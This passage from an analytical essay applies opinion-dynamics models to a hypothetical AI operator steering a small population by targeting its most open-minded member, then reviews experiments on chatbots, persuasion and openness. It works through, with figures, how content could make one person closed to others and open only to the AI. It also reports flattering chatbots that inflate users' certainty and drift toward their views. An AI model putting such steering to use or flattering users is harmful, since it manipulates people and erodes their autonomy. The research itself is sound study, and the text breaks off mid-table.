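If the content widens C's bound from 0.65 to 1 once the camps have settled, nothing changes, because C's bound already covers both camps and whether they respond to C depends on their own bounds. Before the camps had settled, more openness in C even did harm, because it pulled C away from B.

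In large populations, changing people's openness can either help or hinder consensus. In Schawe and Hernández's simulations, raising the highest bound from 0.3 to 0.4 destroyed consensus. Content that made the most open people more open could therefore prevent agreement, and lowering the highest bound from 0.4 to 0.3 could restore it. This is only a rough guide, because Schawe and Hernández redrew everyone's bound from a new range instead of altering the bounds of a chosen minority.

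Suppose the content narrows C's bound to below 0.375. C then no longer hears either camp and stays at 0.525. An opinion poll would show no change, even though the only person who was listening to both camps has stopped.

A third possibility is that C becomes open to the AI and closed to people, which makes steering easier. In the earlier example, the content needed the weight of six people to overcome the pull of the other four. If C ignores those four, content with the weight of one person can take C along the same route. A and B follow as before, since they still hear C.

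The result is different once the content stops. With fixed bounds, all five people agreed at 0.74. When the AI changes openness, the other four meet at 0.74, but C stays at 0.85 and is influenced by nobody, and the four gradually move up to join C. The model still predicts agreement, but C has become a stubborn agent whose position the operator chose. The argument rested on the hope that open-minded people would carry views between the camps, and C no longer takes in views from either.

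### When the closed-minded listen further, or less far

The argument depends more on the bounds of people who never see the content. Suppose the bounds of A, B, D and E rise from 0.25 to 0.40 after the camps have settled. C is 0.375 from each camp, so both camps now hear C:

| Round | A and B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.525 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.525 | 0.692 |
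| 3 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

All five agree at 0.525 without any steering. If only their bounds towards C rise to 0.40 and their bounds towards one another stay at 0.25, agreement takes one round longer. An AI system that could make closed-minded people slightly more willing to listen to C would not need to change C's opinion.

The improvement comes all at once. A rise from 0.25 to 0.37 would have changed nobody's opinion, but a further rise of 0.005 would have united everyone. Kurz (2025) proved in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* that changes always come in steps like this when everyone has the same bound. For any given starting opinions, there are only finitely many values of the bound at which the opinions start to develop differently. If four people start at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, every shared bound from 1/3 up to but not including 0.361 produces the same opinions in every round,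 and the four end in agreement. With a bound slightly below 1/3, nobody ever moves. An error in measuring openness therefore changes the prediction if it crosses one of these values and is harmless otherwise. Kurz's proof relies on the fact that opinions under a shared bound stop moving after a limited number of rounds, which is not guaranteed when people have different bounds.

Openness might also change only while people are being exposed to the content, but a temporary change can still have permanent results. If the four bounds return to 0.25 after two rounds at 0.40, A and B are by then only 0.167 from C and keep moving, so everyone still agrees at 0.525. If the bounds return after a single round, A and B are exactly 0.25 from C. The HK rule counts a gap equal to the bound as within range, so everyone eventually agrees. Li and colleagues count it as out of range, so the camps stop at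 0.275 and 0.775. The model gives no usable prediction for the single-round case, because the result depends on a convention that has no meaning for real people.

A small decrease in openness can stop the steering. On the route where C stays 0.24 above the left pair, A and B are together at 0.21 after two rounds and C is at 0.45. If their bound towards C now falls from 0.25 to 0.225, they no longer hear C, and keeping C 0.24 above them no longer moves them. The content still moves C wherever the operator wants, so an operator who tracked only the people shown the content would see no sign that the steering had stopped.

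### Bounds that grow with agreement and shrink with refusal

So far the bounds have changed by assumption. Li and colleagues wrote down a rule for how they change. Each pair of connected agents shares one bound $c$, and every exchange replaces it with a new bound $c'$:

$$c' = c + \gamma(1 - c) \;\text{ after a success}, \qquad c' = \delta c \;\text{ after a failure}.$$

If two agents' opinions differ by less than the bound $c$, the exchange succeeds and the agents influence each other. The bound then grows by a fraction $\gamma$ of its distance to 1. After a failed exchange, the bound is multiplied by $\delta$. Both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ lie between 0 and 1. With $\delta$ at 0.5, one failure cuts a bound of 0.25 to 0.125, and five in a row cut it to less than 0.01. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 and $\delta$ to 1 gives the model with fixed bounds.

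Li and colleagues proved that in the HK version every pair's bound converges to either 0 or 1, as long as $\gamma$ is above 0 and $\delta$ is below 1. Each agent's opinion still converges, so any two agents end up with either different opinions or the same one. If they end up with different opinions, their exchanges eventually all fail and their bound shrinks towards 0. If they end up with the same opinion, the gap between them eventually stays below $\gamma$. One successful exchange after that point raises their bound to at least $\gamma$, so every later exchange succeeds and the bound climbs towards 1. If no exchange succeeds after that point, the bound shrinks towards 0 even though the two agents agree.

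An example with three people shows how this last case can happen. They start at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, every pair has a bound of 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The outer two are 0.4 apart and cannot influence each other, but the person in the middle influences both. The gap between them therefore halves in every round, to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. The outer pair's bound also halves, to 0.125, 0.0625, 0.031 and so on, so it always stays below the gap. The two get arbitrarily close to 0.5 without ever influencing each other. With fixed bounds, all three would have influenced one another from the second round and agreed completely.

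This matters for premise 5, that the outcome lasts. Suppose a scandal later moves one of the outer two people by 0.1. With a fixed bound of 0.25, the other would respond and the gap would close. Under the adaptive rule, only the person in the middle still connects them, so the disagreement stays if that person has left. A poll taken before the scandal would have shown the same consensus in both cases.

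Li and colleagues ran the HK version with 1,000 agents who could all hear one another. Adaptive bounds tended to produce fewer large clusters than fixed ones, and every run with $\gamma$ at 0.05 or more ended with a single large cluster, even when the starting bound was 0.02. Agreement took more rounds, in some cases up to 10,000 times as many.

More surprisingly, punishing failure more harshly (a smaller $\delta$) also tended to reduce the number of large clusters. Li and colleagues suggest that agents who quickly stop hearing distant opinions no longer average conflicting ones, which may help the rest agree. If so, content that makes people less willing to hear distant views would not necessarily increase fragmentation.

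In these results, a run can count as a consensus even if many agents are outside the main cluster. Li and colleagues call a cluster major if it has more than 1 per cent of the agents, and count any run with exactly one major cluster as a consensus. On a Facebook network of 14,917 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, every run with $\gamma$ at 0.005 or more met this definition. But with a starting bound of 0.02 and $\delta$ at 0.9 or less, that network also had over 4,000 minor clusters, so more than a quarter of its members were outside the main one.

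Adaptive bounds also did not reduce the number of clusters in one test of the DW version. On a network of 379 researchers linked by joint papers, they produced at least as many major clusters as fixed bounds.

All these agents start with the same bound and see no outside content, so the runs do not test targeted exposure. To see how the rule affects a population with one open-minded member, C, we can apply it to the five people at their original positions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. Each person now needs a separate bound towards each of the others, because C can hear D without D hearing C. C's bounds start at 0.65 and everyone else's at 0.25, with $\gamma$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.5.

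In the first round, B hears C, and B's bound towards C grows from 0.25 to 0.325. C jumps to 0.48, which is 0.28 from B. With fixed bounds, C stopped influencing A and B at this point. Now B still hears C and moves towards it, and A follows B. D and E are too far from C to hear it in the first round, so their bounds towards C halve. The bounds keep halving, while C closes only about 7 per cent of its remaining gap to D and E in each round, so they never hear C. They stay at 0.9, and the other three drift up to them. After about 60 rounds, all five opinions are within 0.01 of 0.9.

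The adaptive rule has turned two camps into one without any AI content. With $\delta$ at 0.5, any $\gamma$ above 0.04 produces this outcome, and any smaller value leaves the camps at 0.15 and 0.9. But the agreement is far from the starting average of 0.48, because the camp that listened to C has moved all the way to the unchanged opinion of the camp that never did.

### When certainty spreads from person to person

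Under the rule of Li and colleagues, openness responds to whether an exchange succeeded. In an older family of models, people also pick up certainty or doubt from whoever influences them. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, called theirs the relative-agreement model. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and each person $i$ has an opinion $x_i$ and an uncertainty $u_i$, which plays the part of the confidence bound. The opinions that $i$ finds acceptable form a segment from $x_i - u_i$ to $x_i + u_i$. When $i$ speaks to $j$, the effect depends on the length over which their segments overlap:

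$$h_{ij} = \min(x_i + u_i,\; x_j + u_j) - \max(x_i - u_i,\; x_j - u_j).$$

If $h_{ij}$ is greater than $u_i$, both the opinion and the uncertainty of the listener move towards the speaker's:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu\left(\frac{h_{ij}}{u_i} - 1\right)(x_i - x_j), \qquad u_j \leftarrow u_j + \mu\left(\frac{h_{ij}}{u_i} - 1\right)(u_i - u_j).$$

Otherwise nothing happens. The division by $u_i$ makes confident speakers more persuasive.

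Suppose a confident speaker at 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.1, talks to a moderate at 0, with an uncertainty of 1, and $\mu$ is 0.5. The speaker's whole segment lies inside the moderate's, so the moderate moves halfway, to 0.4, and the moderate's uncertainty drops to 0.55. The moderate has no effect on the speaker. The meeting also means that another moderate at −0.5, with an uncertainty of 1, can no longer influence the first moderate, as it could have before.

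Under this rule, a speaker can make a listener less open much more easily than more open. With $\mu$ at 0.5, a single meeting can cut the listener's uncertainty by almost half but can't raise it by more than about 9 per cent. A more uncertain speaker has more uncertainty to pass on but less influence, and one at least twice as uncertain as the listener has no effect. If people resembled these agents, an AI system that wrote confidently would persuade more and leave its readers less open, and one that wrote tentatively would have trouble making closed-minded readers more open.

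Deffuant and colleagues started with mostly moderate populations and placed a few confident extremists at both ends of the scale. The example runs had 200 agents:

| Moderates' starting uncertainty | Share of extremists | Where the moderates ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% not drawn to either extreme |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% at one extreme, 56% at the other |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% at one extreme |
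| 1.4, different random draw | 10% | all but one near the centre |

The run that ended at one extreme shows the risk of judging success too early. The moderates first gathered near the centre and grew more certain as they did so. Their cluster was slightly off-centre, so they lost contact with the farther group of extremists first, and the nearer group then gradually drew them in. An operator who measured the spread of opinion during the first phase would have seen a moderate consensus and might well have withdrawn the content.

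How often this happens is uncertain. Two researchers later wrote separate programs from the published rules. They found all three kinds of outcome but could not reproduce the original map of where each occurs. In their runs, a move to one extreme was never the usual result and needed a larger share of extremists.

The most useful comparison for premise 6 is one that Deffuant and colleagues made to check their own result. They kept the populations the same and changed only the rule for uncertainty. For moderates who started with an uncertainty above about 1.2, equivalent to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes were:

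| What happens to uncertainty | Where very open moderates end up |
|---|---|
| It stays fixed | the centre |
| It moves towards the other person's | the centre or one extreme |
| It shrinks steadily with experience | almost always the centre |

Under the first rule, the moderates keep hearing both extremes, which balance each other. Under the last, they soon become too closed to hear either. They risk being drawn to an extreme under the rules in between, where their openness shrinks just enough to cut off one side. If an AI system were found to make people less open, researchers would therefore need to measure how much and how fast before they could tell whether its users were at greater risk.

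A variant by three of the same researchers shows how much also depends on the exact form of the rule. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, replaced the overlap of segments with a weight that declines smoothly with distance:

$$g = e^{-\left(\frac{x - x'}{u}\right)^2}, \qquad x \leftarrow \frac{x + g\,x'}{1 + g}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{u + g\,u'}{1 + g}.$$

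Here $x$ and $u$ belong to the listener, and $x'$ and $u'$ to the speaker. The same three outcomes appeared in example runs with 100 moderates and five extremists at each end. A starting uncertainty of 0.1 led to the centre, 0.5 to both extremes, and 1.2 to one extreme.

But tentative content has a different effect under this rule. If a listener with an uncertainty of 0.2 meets a speaker who has the same opinion and an uncertainty of 1, the listener's uncertainty triples to 0.6. In the relative-agreement model, the same meeting has no effect. Two reasonable-looking models, by largely the same people, therefore make conflicting predictions about whether an AI system could make closed-minded people more open by expressing doubt.

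Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, used a simpler rule in which each agent adopts the average bound of everyone it currently hears. A source that never changes its mind has a bound of 0, so hearing it makes people more closed-minded. If the steering content, with its weight of six people, also counts as six bounds of 0, C's bound falls from 0.65 to 0.15 in the first round and to 0.07 in the second. C immediately stops hearing D and E, and soon the content can hardly steer C, because content more than 0.07 from C's opinion has no effect. Even without any content, averaging with four closed-minded people would cut C's bound to 0.33 in one round.

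Averaging of this kind also removes the differences in openness that can lead a mixed population to form one large cluster. If the bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 in Lorenz's mixed DW population had first averaged out to 0.165, the usual rule of thumb would predict three large clusters instead of one.

Narrower bounds can also protect people. Douven and Hegselmann simulated 50 truth-seekers, who hear other agents and receive evidence about a true value, together with campaigners who always state the same false value. When the truth was 0.65 and the campaigners stated 0.75, almost no truth-seekers ended at the truth with fixed bounds, but almost all did with changing bounds. When the campaigners stated 0.9, the change made little difference. Agents who received no evidence and relied on others were more likely to end up agreeing with the campaigners in two of the three settings compared. Douven and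 Hegselmann decline to recommend changing bounds in general.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing openness, however. In the runs that compared how many truth-seekers reached the truth, the fixed bounds were all 0.1, while the changing ones started at random values between 0 and 0.2. Some of the difference may therefore come from the initial variety in openness.

### What an operator could correct by measuring openness

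An operator who knew that premise 6 was false could measure openness repeatedly and adjust the content. This would deal with some of the failures but not all of them:

| How openness changes | What happens to the earlier predictions | Does measuring it help the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| The receptive group becomes more open | Agreement may appear or disappear | Yes, if the operator knows the whole population's bounds |
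| The receptive group becomes closed to everything | Steering stops working | Only if the operator acts before the bounds collapse |
| The receptive group opens to the AI and closes to people | Steering gets easier, and the operator alone sets the outcome | The operator has no reason to correct it |
| The closed-minded listen further to the group | Agreement needs no steering once a threshold is passed | Yes, the operator can stop |
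| The closed-minded listen less far to the group | The planned content moves nobody else | Yes, while the bound is large enough to work with |
| The change lasts only as long as the exposure | The outcome depends on how long that is | Yes, if measurement is fast enough |

The small drop from 0.25 to 0.225 is easy to correct. Suppose the operator notices after one round that A and B have not moved, measures their new bound towards C, and from then on keeps C 0.22 above them instead of 0.24. The pair starts moving again, and all five people agree in round 9 instead of round 8, at 0.71 instead of 0.74. If the operator instead continues with the planned content without measuring, C moves to 0.53 in that same round, which is 0.32 above the pair and out of reach even if their bound returns to 0.25.

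Under the rule of Li and colleagues, each round of delay makes the repair harder, because A and B's bound towards C halves whenever they fail to hear C. If the bound starts at 0.25, the operator has to bring C within 0.125 of them after one failure and within 0.0625 after two. An operator who does this after the first failure can restore the bound quickly, because with $\gamma$ at 0.1 two successful exchanges raise it from 0.125 to 0.29. But C has to move back almost to the pair's own opinion, which delays progress towards the other camp.

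If $\delta$ is 0, one failure ends the relationship permanently, because the bound falls to 0 and no two opinions can be less than 0 apart. Knowing this would not help the operator, since no content could reach A and B through C. The same is true once the averaging rule has reduced C's bound to nearly 0. In both cases the operator's model may be perfectly accurate, but C is no longer open-minded, or the trust that made C useful is gone.

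The operator would also have to survey people who never saw the content, such as A and B, because the spillover depends on how willing they are to hear C. A survey of only those who saw the content could measure how willing C is to hear the AI, and perhaps how willing C is to hear D, but not how willing A and B are to hear C.

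## What experiments show about AI and openness

In the five-person examples, the modeller chose how openness changed. Researchers have since tested whether it changes in real people by asking how willing they are to hear the other side after reading a message from an AI system or talking to one. Much of the research on AI persuasion measures opinions instead. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI models, and the researchers recorded how much their opinions changed. That bears on premise 3, that content moves the people who see it. Testing premise 6, that content leaves their openness unchanged, requires measuring openness itself, because people can change their minds without becoming more willing to listen.

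Several of the studies below report effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means that 58 per cent of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

### The same words under a different label

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave about 2,100 people a message that argued against their view, and varied only who had supposedly written it. In the first two of their four experiments, the message was about universal healthcare. People who believed ChatGPT had written it found the source less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than did people who attributed it to another participant or to an expert. The largest difference was in perceived intent to persuade,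 which averaged 6.54 for the expert and 5.26 for ChatGPT.

The other two experiments measured receptiveness itself. In one, 529 people read a message about vaccination attributed to either the AI model Bard or a social media influencer. In the other, 665 people read a message about gun control attributed to either the AI model PaLM 2 or an advocacy group. In both experiments, people reported being more receptive to the opposing position when they thought the message came from AI (p < 0.001). In the gun control experiment, they also felt slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). Lu and colleagues report no follow-up.

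Many people already discount what influencers and advocacy groups tell them, so part of the difference may reflect distrust of these sources rather than trust in AI. The experiments also had no group that read nothing, so they compare openness to two speakers but don't show that anyone's openness rose. In the notation for separate bounds, the results suggest that $c_{ij}$ is larger when $j$ is an AI system than when $j$ is a lobby group. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports Tormala's caution that people may be just as receptive to an AI message that is false.

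A later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern in how people see AI. Participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Some knew it was a chatbot, while others thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 percentage points in the first group and by about 13 in the second ($d$ = 0.30 for the difference). Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral ($d$ = 0.52) and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds ($d$ = 0.26).

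Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This could have favoured the human label, although these 87 had started with beliefs similar to those of the other participants. About 550 people remained, including a control group. The main outcome was belief, not openness, but Lu and colleagues used perceived neutrality to help explain why people were more receptive to AI.

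Other evidence on labels is also mixed. Ballot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, on conspiracy theories in general, that found no difference between the labels. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they had debated an AI moved towards their opponent's position more often, but they may have guessed it was an AI because they had come to agree with it. The research summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* suggests that people tend to prefer human messages when they know the source.

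An operator therefore couldn't rely on an AI label to widen anyone's confidence bound. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially on health matters. If so, the findings of Lu and colleagues, who used the names of early chatbots, may be out of date.

### A chatbot that listens

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, kept the AI label constant and varied the chatbot's manner. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 US adults chatted with an AI. Most discussed whichever of four political issues they held the most extreme view on. One chatbot argued against them bluntly, while another argued against them but acknowledged their points, hedged its claims and asked questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

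The blunt chatbot and the listening one moderated opinions about equally ($d$ = 0.28 and 0.27 compared with the control group), but their effects on openness differed. The listening chatbot raised intellectual humility ($d$ = 0.26), which the survey measured with statements such as "I am open to new information" about the issue. Compared with the blunt chatbot, it also left people more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them ($d$ = 0.29) and much more willing to talk to the same AI again ($d$ = 1.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, 61 per cent of the people who talked to the listening chatbot were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them than the average person who talked to the blunt one, and 91 per cent were more willing to talk to the AI again.

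Even the smaller effect may not mean that the listening chatbot made anyone more open. Hruschka and Appel measured willingness to talk only after the conversation, so the blunt chatbot may instead have made people less willing. Participants' thermometer ratings of people who disagreed with them suggest that both happened. Those ratings were 0.55 higher after the listening chatbot than after the blunt one, but only 0.23 higher than after the firefighter chat, so more than half of the gap came from the blunt chatbot making people colder.

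People also adopted the listening chatbot's manner while talking to it, writing more receptively than those who talked to the blunt one ($d$ = 0.61). The difference disappeared when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel did not contact participants again, so nobody knows how long the rise in humility lasted.

A single message can raise stated openness as well. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked 3,340 party supporters in the US and the UK to write down a political position that mattered to them. A language model then wrote a counterargument in the voice of a social media user. The experiment randomly varied whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful or disrespectful, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and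 which party, if any, it named.

Evidence and respect in the counterargument each increased people's self-reported openness to other views, measured by an index of three survey questions (p < 0.01). The writer's party and willingness to compromise did not affect openness. None of the variations affected people's positions or how certain they were of them. The only action to hear more that the experiment recorded was clicking a link to learn about the issue. Half of the participants clicked it, and the style of the counterargument did not affect whether they did.

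The best evidence that AI can make people more open to others comes from an experiment in which people talked to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, an AI assistant suggested rewordings to people having a divisive political conversation, and they could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. Afterwards they were more willing to understand opposing views and to let others express them, both with their partner and in politics generally. Practice with a real opponent may explain why this openness extended further than it did after a chat with a bot.

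### More moderate opinions, less understanding

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials, with preregistered hypotheses, of a chatbot designed to move people to the middle of a seven-point scale. In the first, 811 US adults had six minutes to discuss US support for Ukraine with a chatbot. The depolarising chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than a control chatbot did ($d$ of about 0.42). The effect was still significant a month later among the 70 per cent who answered a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study.

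People who talked to the depolarising chatbot also reported understanding their opponents better than the control group did, although they felt no warmer towards them. This is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because Walter had instructed the "neutral" control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. The control chatbot may have lowered understanding, which would produce a difference even if the depolarising chatbot had no effect. The follow-up mainly asked about opinion, so the trial can't show whether the difference in understanding lasted.

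The second trial, with 838 people, was about immigration. It compared the chatbot with a plain list of arguments and with human persuaders, who earned a bonus if they succeeded. The chatbot and the list both made opinions significantly more moderate. The human persuaders had a smaller effect that was not significant, but the three methods did not differ reliably.

Participants' understanding of their opponents did not change after the AI chat, but it fell after the human chat and the list. People who read the list became more moderate but less understanding, so an operator would have been wrong to take their moderation as a sign of openness.

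People's feelings can also change without their opinions changing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people whose chatbot posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed with them, those whose chatbot posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party and thought its members' views were 11.3 points closer to their own, but the participants' own opinions did not change.

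The second of these changes could look like a wider confidence bound. Suppose a person with a bound of 0.25 thinks an opponent is 0.30 away, when the real distance is 0.20, and so ignores them. If a conversation corrects the estimate, the opponent comes into range even though neither the opinions nor the bound has changed. The models can't represent this because they use exact distances, but a survey might well record it as greater openness.

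### What the AI asks people to do

The same chatbot can raise or lower understanding of the other side, depending on the task. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 US participants to argue for or against their own view on a political issue. 469 argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

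| Participant's task | Chatbot's side | Understanding of the other side, compared with an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Defend own view | Against the participant's view | higher ($d$ = 0.74) |
| Argue against own view | For the participant's view | lower ($d$ = 0.53) |

Based on classroom research, Zhu and colleagues had expected more benefit from playing devil's advocate. They suggest that people lost interest in reconsidering their position when a fluent chatbot defended it for them. Among people who argued against their own view, a collaborative chatbot did less harm than a combative one ($d$ = 0.27). The essay groups were small, so the exact effect sizes in the table are uncertain.

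Participants could return two weeks later for a second session on a new issue, and 350 did. Those who had defended their own view felt more positively towards opponents after the first session, but this gain had disappeared by the second. Among those who had argued against their own view, general perspective-taking rose slightly between the sessions ($d$ = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues treat this rise as a hypothesis for further study because they had not planned the analysis and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

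### Flattery, certainty and other people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. People preferred flattering chatbots, which agreed with them, to disagreeable ones, which challenged them. Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. People also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

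Weisbuch and colleagues suggest that the confidence bound may reflect uncertainty. If it does, a chatbot that makes people surer of themselves narrows their bound, and their trust in the chatbot would make the narrowing hard for them to notice.

Flattery can also make people less willing to deal with others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single flattering conversation left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they trusted and preferred the flattering models. The conflicts were personal rather than political, but the result closely resembles the case in which C opens to the AI and closes to people.

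*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,968 participants talked to GPT-4. The model had instructions to strengthen their view on a current issue, weaken it, or discuss something non-political. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that any of them increased it.

The second half of that title does not hold in general. The flattery experiments are one counterexample, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes another, a US election experiment in which people supported their preferred candidate more strongly after about six minutes with a chatbot that backed that candidate. Walsh describes other experiments in which AI-written policy messages had their strongest effect on people who already agreed with them. The flattery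 experiments traced the rise in extremity and certainty to one-sided facts, so such facts may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

A chatbot that starts out opposing someone's view may move towards it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned 266 people a controversial topic. Some read a fixed statement against their view, and the rest debated a chatbot that began on the opposite side. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stated position drifted towards theirs, and it drifted further when the chatbot had personal information about them. An operator who tailors conversations to a receptive group might therefore flatter it by accident.

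### When people learn what the AI is for

People may resent finding out that an AI system is trying to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK about a planned campaign contact by either a human or an AI chatbot, meant either to inform or to persuade.

In both countries, people judged the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An openly persuasive aim had the same five effects. But the AI label did not clearly reduce willingness to take part in the conversation in either country, and a persuasive aim reduced it only in the UK.

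The disclosure came before any contact, so the experiment shows what people expect to feel. When researchers disclosed AI authorship afterwards, the reaction was much milder. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, participants rated debate contributions and then learned that AI had written some. Over 90 per cent did not change their opinion about using AI in public debates, and those who did became more favourable to it but also saw more need for regulation.

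No participants in either experiment were told that a system had selected them because it classified them as easy to persuade. C would learn this if the targeted exposure became public. That is more personal than learning that a text came from a machine, and might well provoke a stronger reaction. A and B might also trust C less once they knew, and testing that would require an experiment on people who had never seen the content.

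### From a survey answer to a confidence bound

In the HK model, listening to someone and moving towards them are the same thing, but the experiments show that people can do one without the other. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues raised people's stated openness without changing their positions, and Walter's list of arguments changed people's positions while understanding fell.

Hruschka and Appel came closest to testing whether a survey answer works like a confidence bound. In their second experiment, they measured intellectual humility before and after the conversation. If humility were a bound, people who started with more of it should have changed their views more when the chatbot argued against them, but they did not. This doesn't quite rule the idea out, because the chatbot's arguments might have fallen within almost everyone's bound, in which case a larger bound would have made no difference.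 Still, the result suggests that an operator may not be able to pick a receptive group by asking people how open they are.

There is also no way to convert the average rise in humility in that experiment, 0.2 points on a seven-point scale across all groups, into a change in $\varepsilon$. The exact change matters because, in the five-person example, widening the bound had no effect until it reached a threshold. A small average rise in openness could therefore affect a population greatly or not at all.

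Behavioural tests avoid some of the problems of self-report. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 1,200 people in the UK to give reasons for and against their own position. A participant passed if opponents agreed with the participant's reasons for the other side at least as much as with reasons from people who held that view. This shows whether someone understands the other side, but a person can state an opposing argument well and remain unmoved by it.

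To measure a change in the bound, researchers would need to vary the distance between people's opinions and the ones they are shown. They could give some people several weeks of AI-selected content and others none, then show everyone opinions at randomly chosen distances from their own and record how far each person moved. If the content had widened people's bounds, those who had seen it would move toward distant opinions that the others ignored. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the AI, a friend and a stranger as the source, since people might have a different bound for each. None of the experiments above used this design.

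### Which change in openness is most likely

Openness probably does change, so premise 6 looks false as a general claim. The direction depends on what the AI does. Respectful disagreement tends to make people slightly more open, and flattery makes them more certain of themselves. No study found people becoming closed to everyone at once, as agents do in models where the confidence bound shrinks to almost nothing.

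Among the alternatives to fixed openness, the evidence best supports giving each person one bound for the AI and another for other people, with the bound for the AI changing more. In Hruschka and Appel's comparison, the effect on willingness to talk to the AI was more than four times the effect on willingness to talk to a human opponent. Only the experiments on flattery support the more worrying version, in which people become more open to the AI and less open to one another. Those experiments are still relevant because people prefer flattering chatbots, so an operator who wants the receptive group to keep coming back has a reason to provide one.

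How long the changes last seems to depend on what changed:

| Study | Time until follow-up | What remained | What had faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | at least four weeks | after disagreement from their own side, people still saw their own party's views as further away | warmth towards the other party, and the sense that its views were closer |
| Zhu and colleagues | two weeks | slightly more perspective-taking in people who had argued against their own view | warmer feelings towards opponents, and greater political tolerance |
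| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | up to 21 days | lower confidence in one's own beliefs | none reported |
| Walter | about a month | more moderate opinions | none reported |

Warmer feelings towards opponents mostly disappeared within weeks, while lower certainty and more moderate opinions lasted longer. Brief contact with AI would therefore increase openness only temporarily if openness depends on feelings towards the other side, but the effect could last at least three weeks if it depends on uncertainty. In the five-person example, even a short-lived increase could have permanent results, but only if everyone revised their opinions before it wore off.

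These results come from a single message or conversation, or at most two sessions. In Chen and Zaman's simulations, leading one reader across half the opinion scale took more than five months of daily posts. Nobody has measured how that much exposure affects openness. Small effects might add up over that time, or wear off as people get used to the content.

These experiments questioned only the people who had read the messages or talked to the chatbots, not their friends or neighbours. The lack of evidence about people who never see the content is the largest gap, because agreement in the models depended more on whether A and B would listen to C than on how open C was.

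## Whether real people have confidence bounds, and whether an AI can find the open-minded ones

In the five-person example, the operator knows that C is the open-minded one. Real people may not have confidence bounds (premise 1), and an AI system may not be able to find the few whose bounds are wide (premise 2). Experimenters can test premise 1 by asking people for an opinion, showing them someone else's, asking again, and plotting how far each person moved against the initial distance between the two opinions.

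Rival theories predict different curves. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) builds these theories from a few components: a pull towards the other opinion that grows with distance, a bias towards similar views that weakens this pull, and a push away from some views. The HK rule combines the pull with the most abrupt form of the bias, a cut-off distance beyond which the pull is zero.

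In the table below, the pull alone moves a person 30 per cent of the way. The gradual version multiplies that 30 per cent by $1/(1+e^{20(d-0.25)})$, where $d$ is the distance, and the last version multiplies it by $1-2d$. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Shift at distance 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
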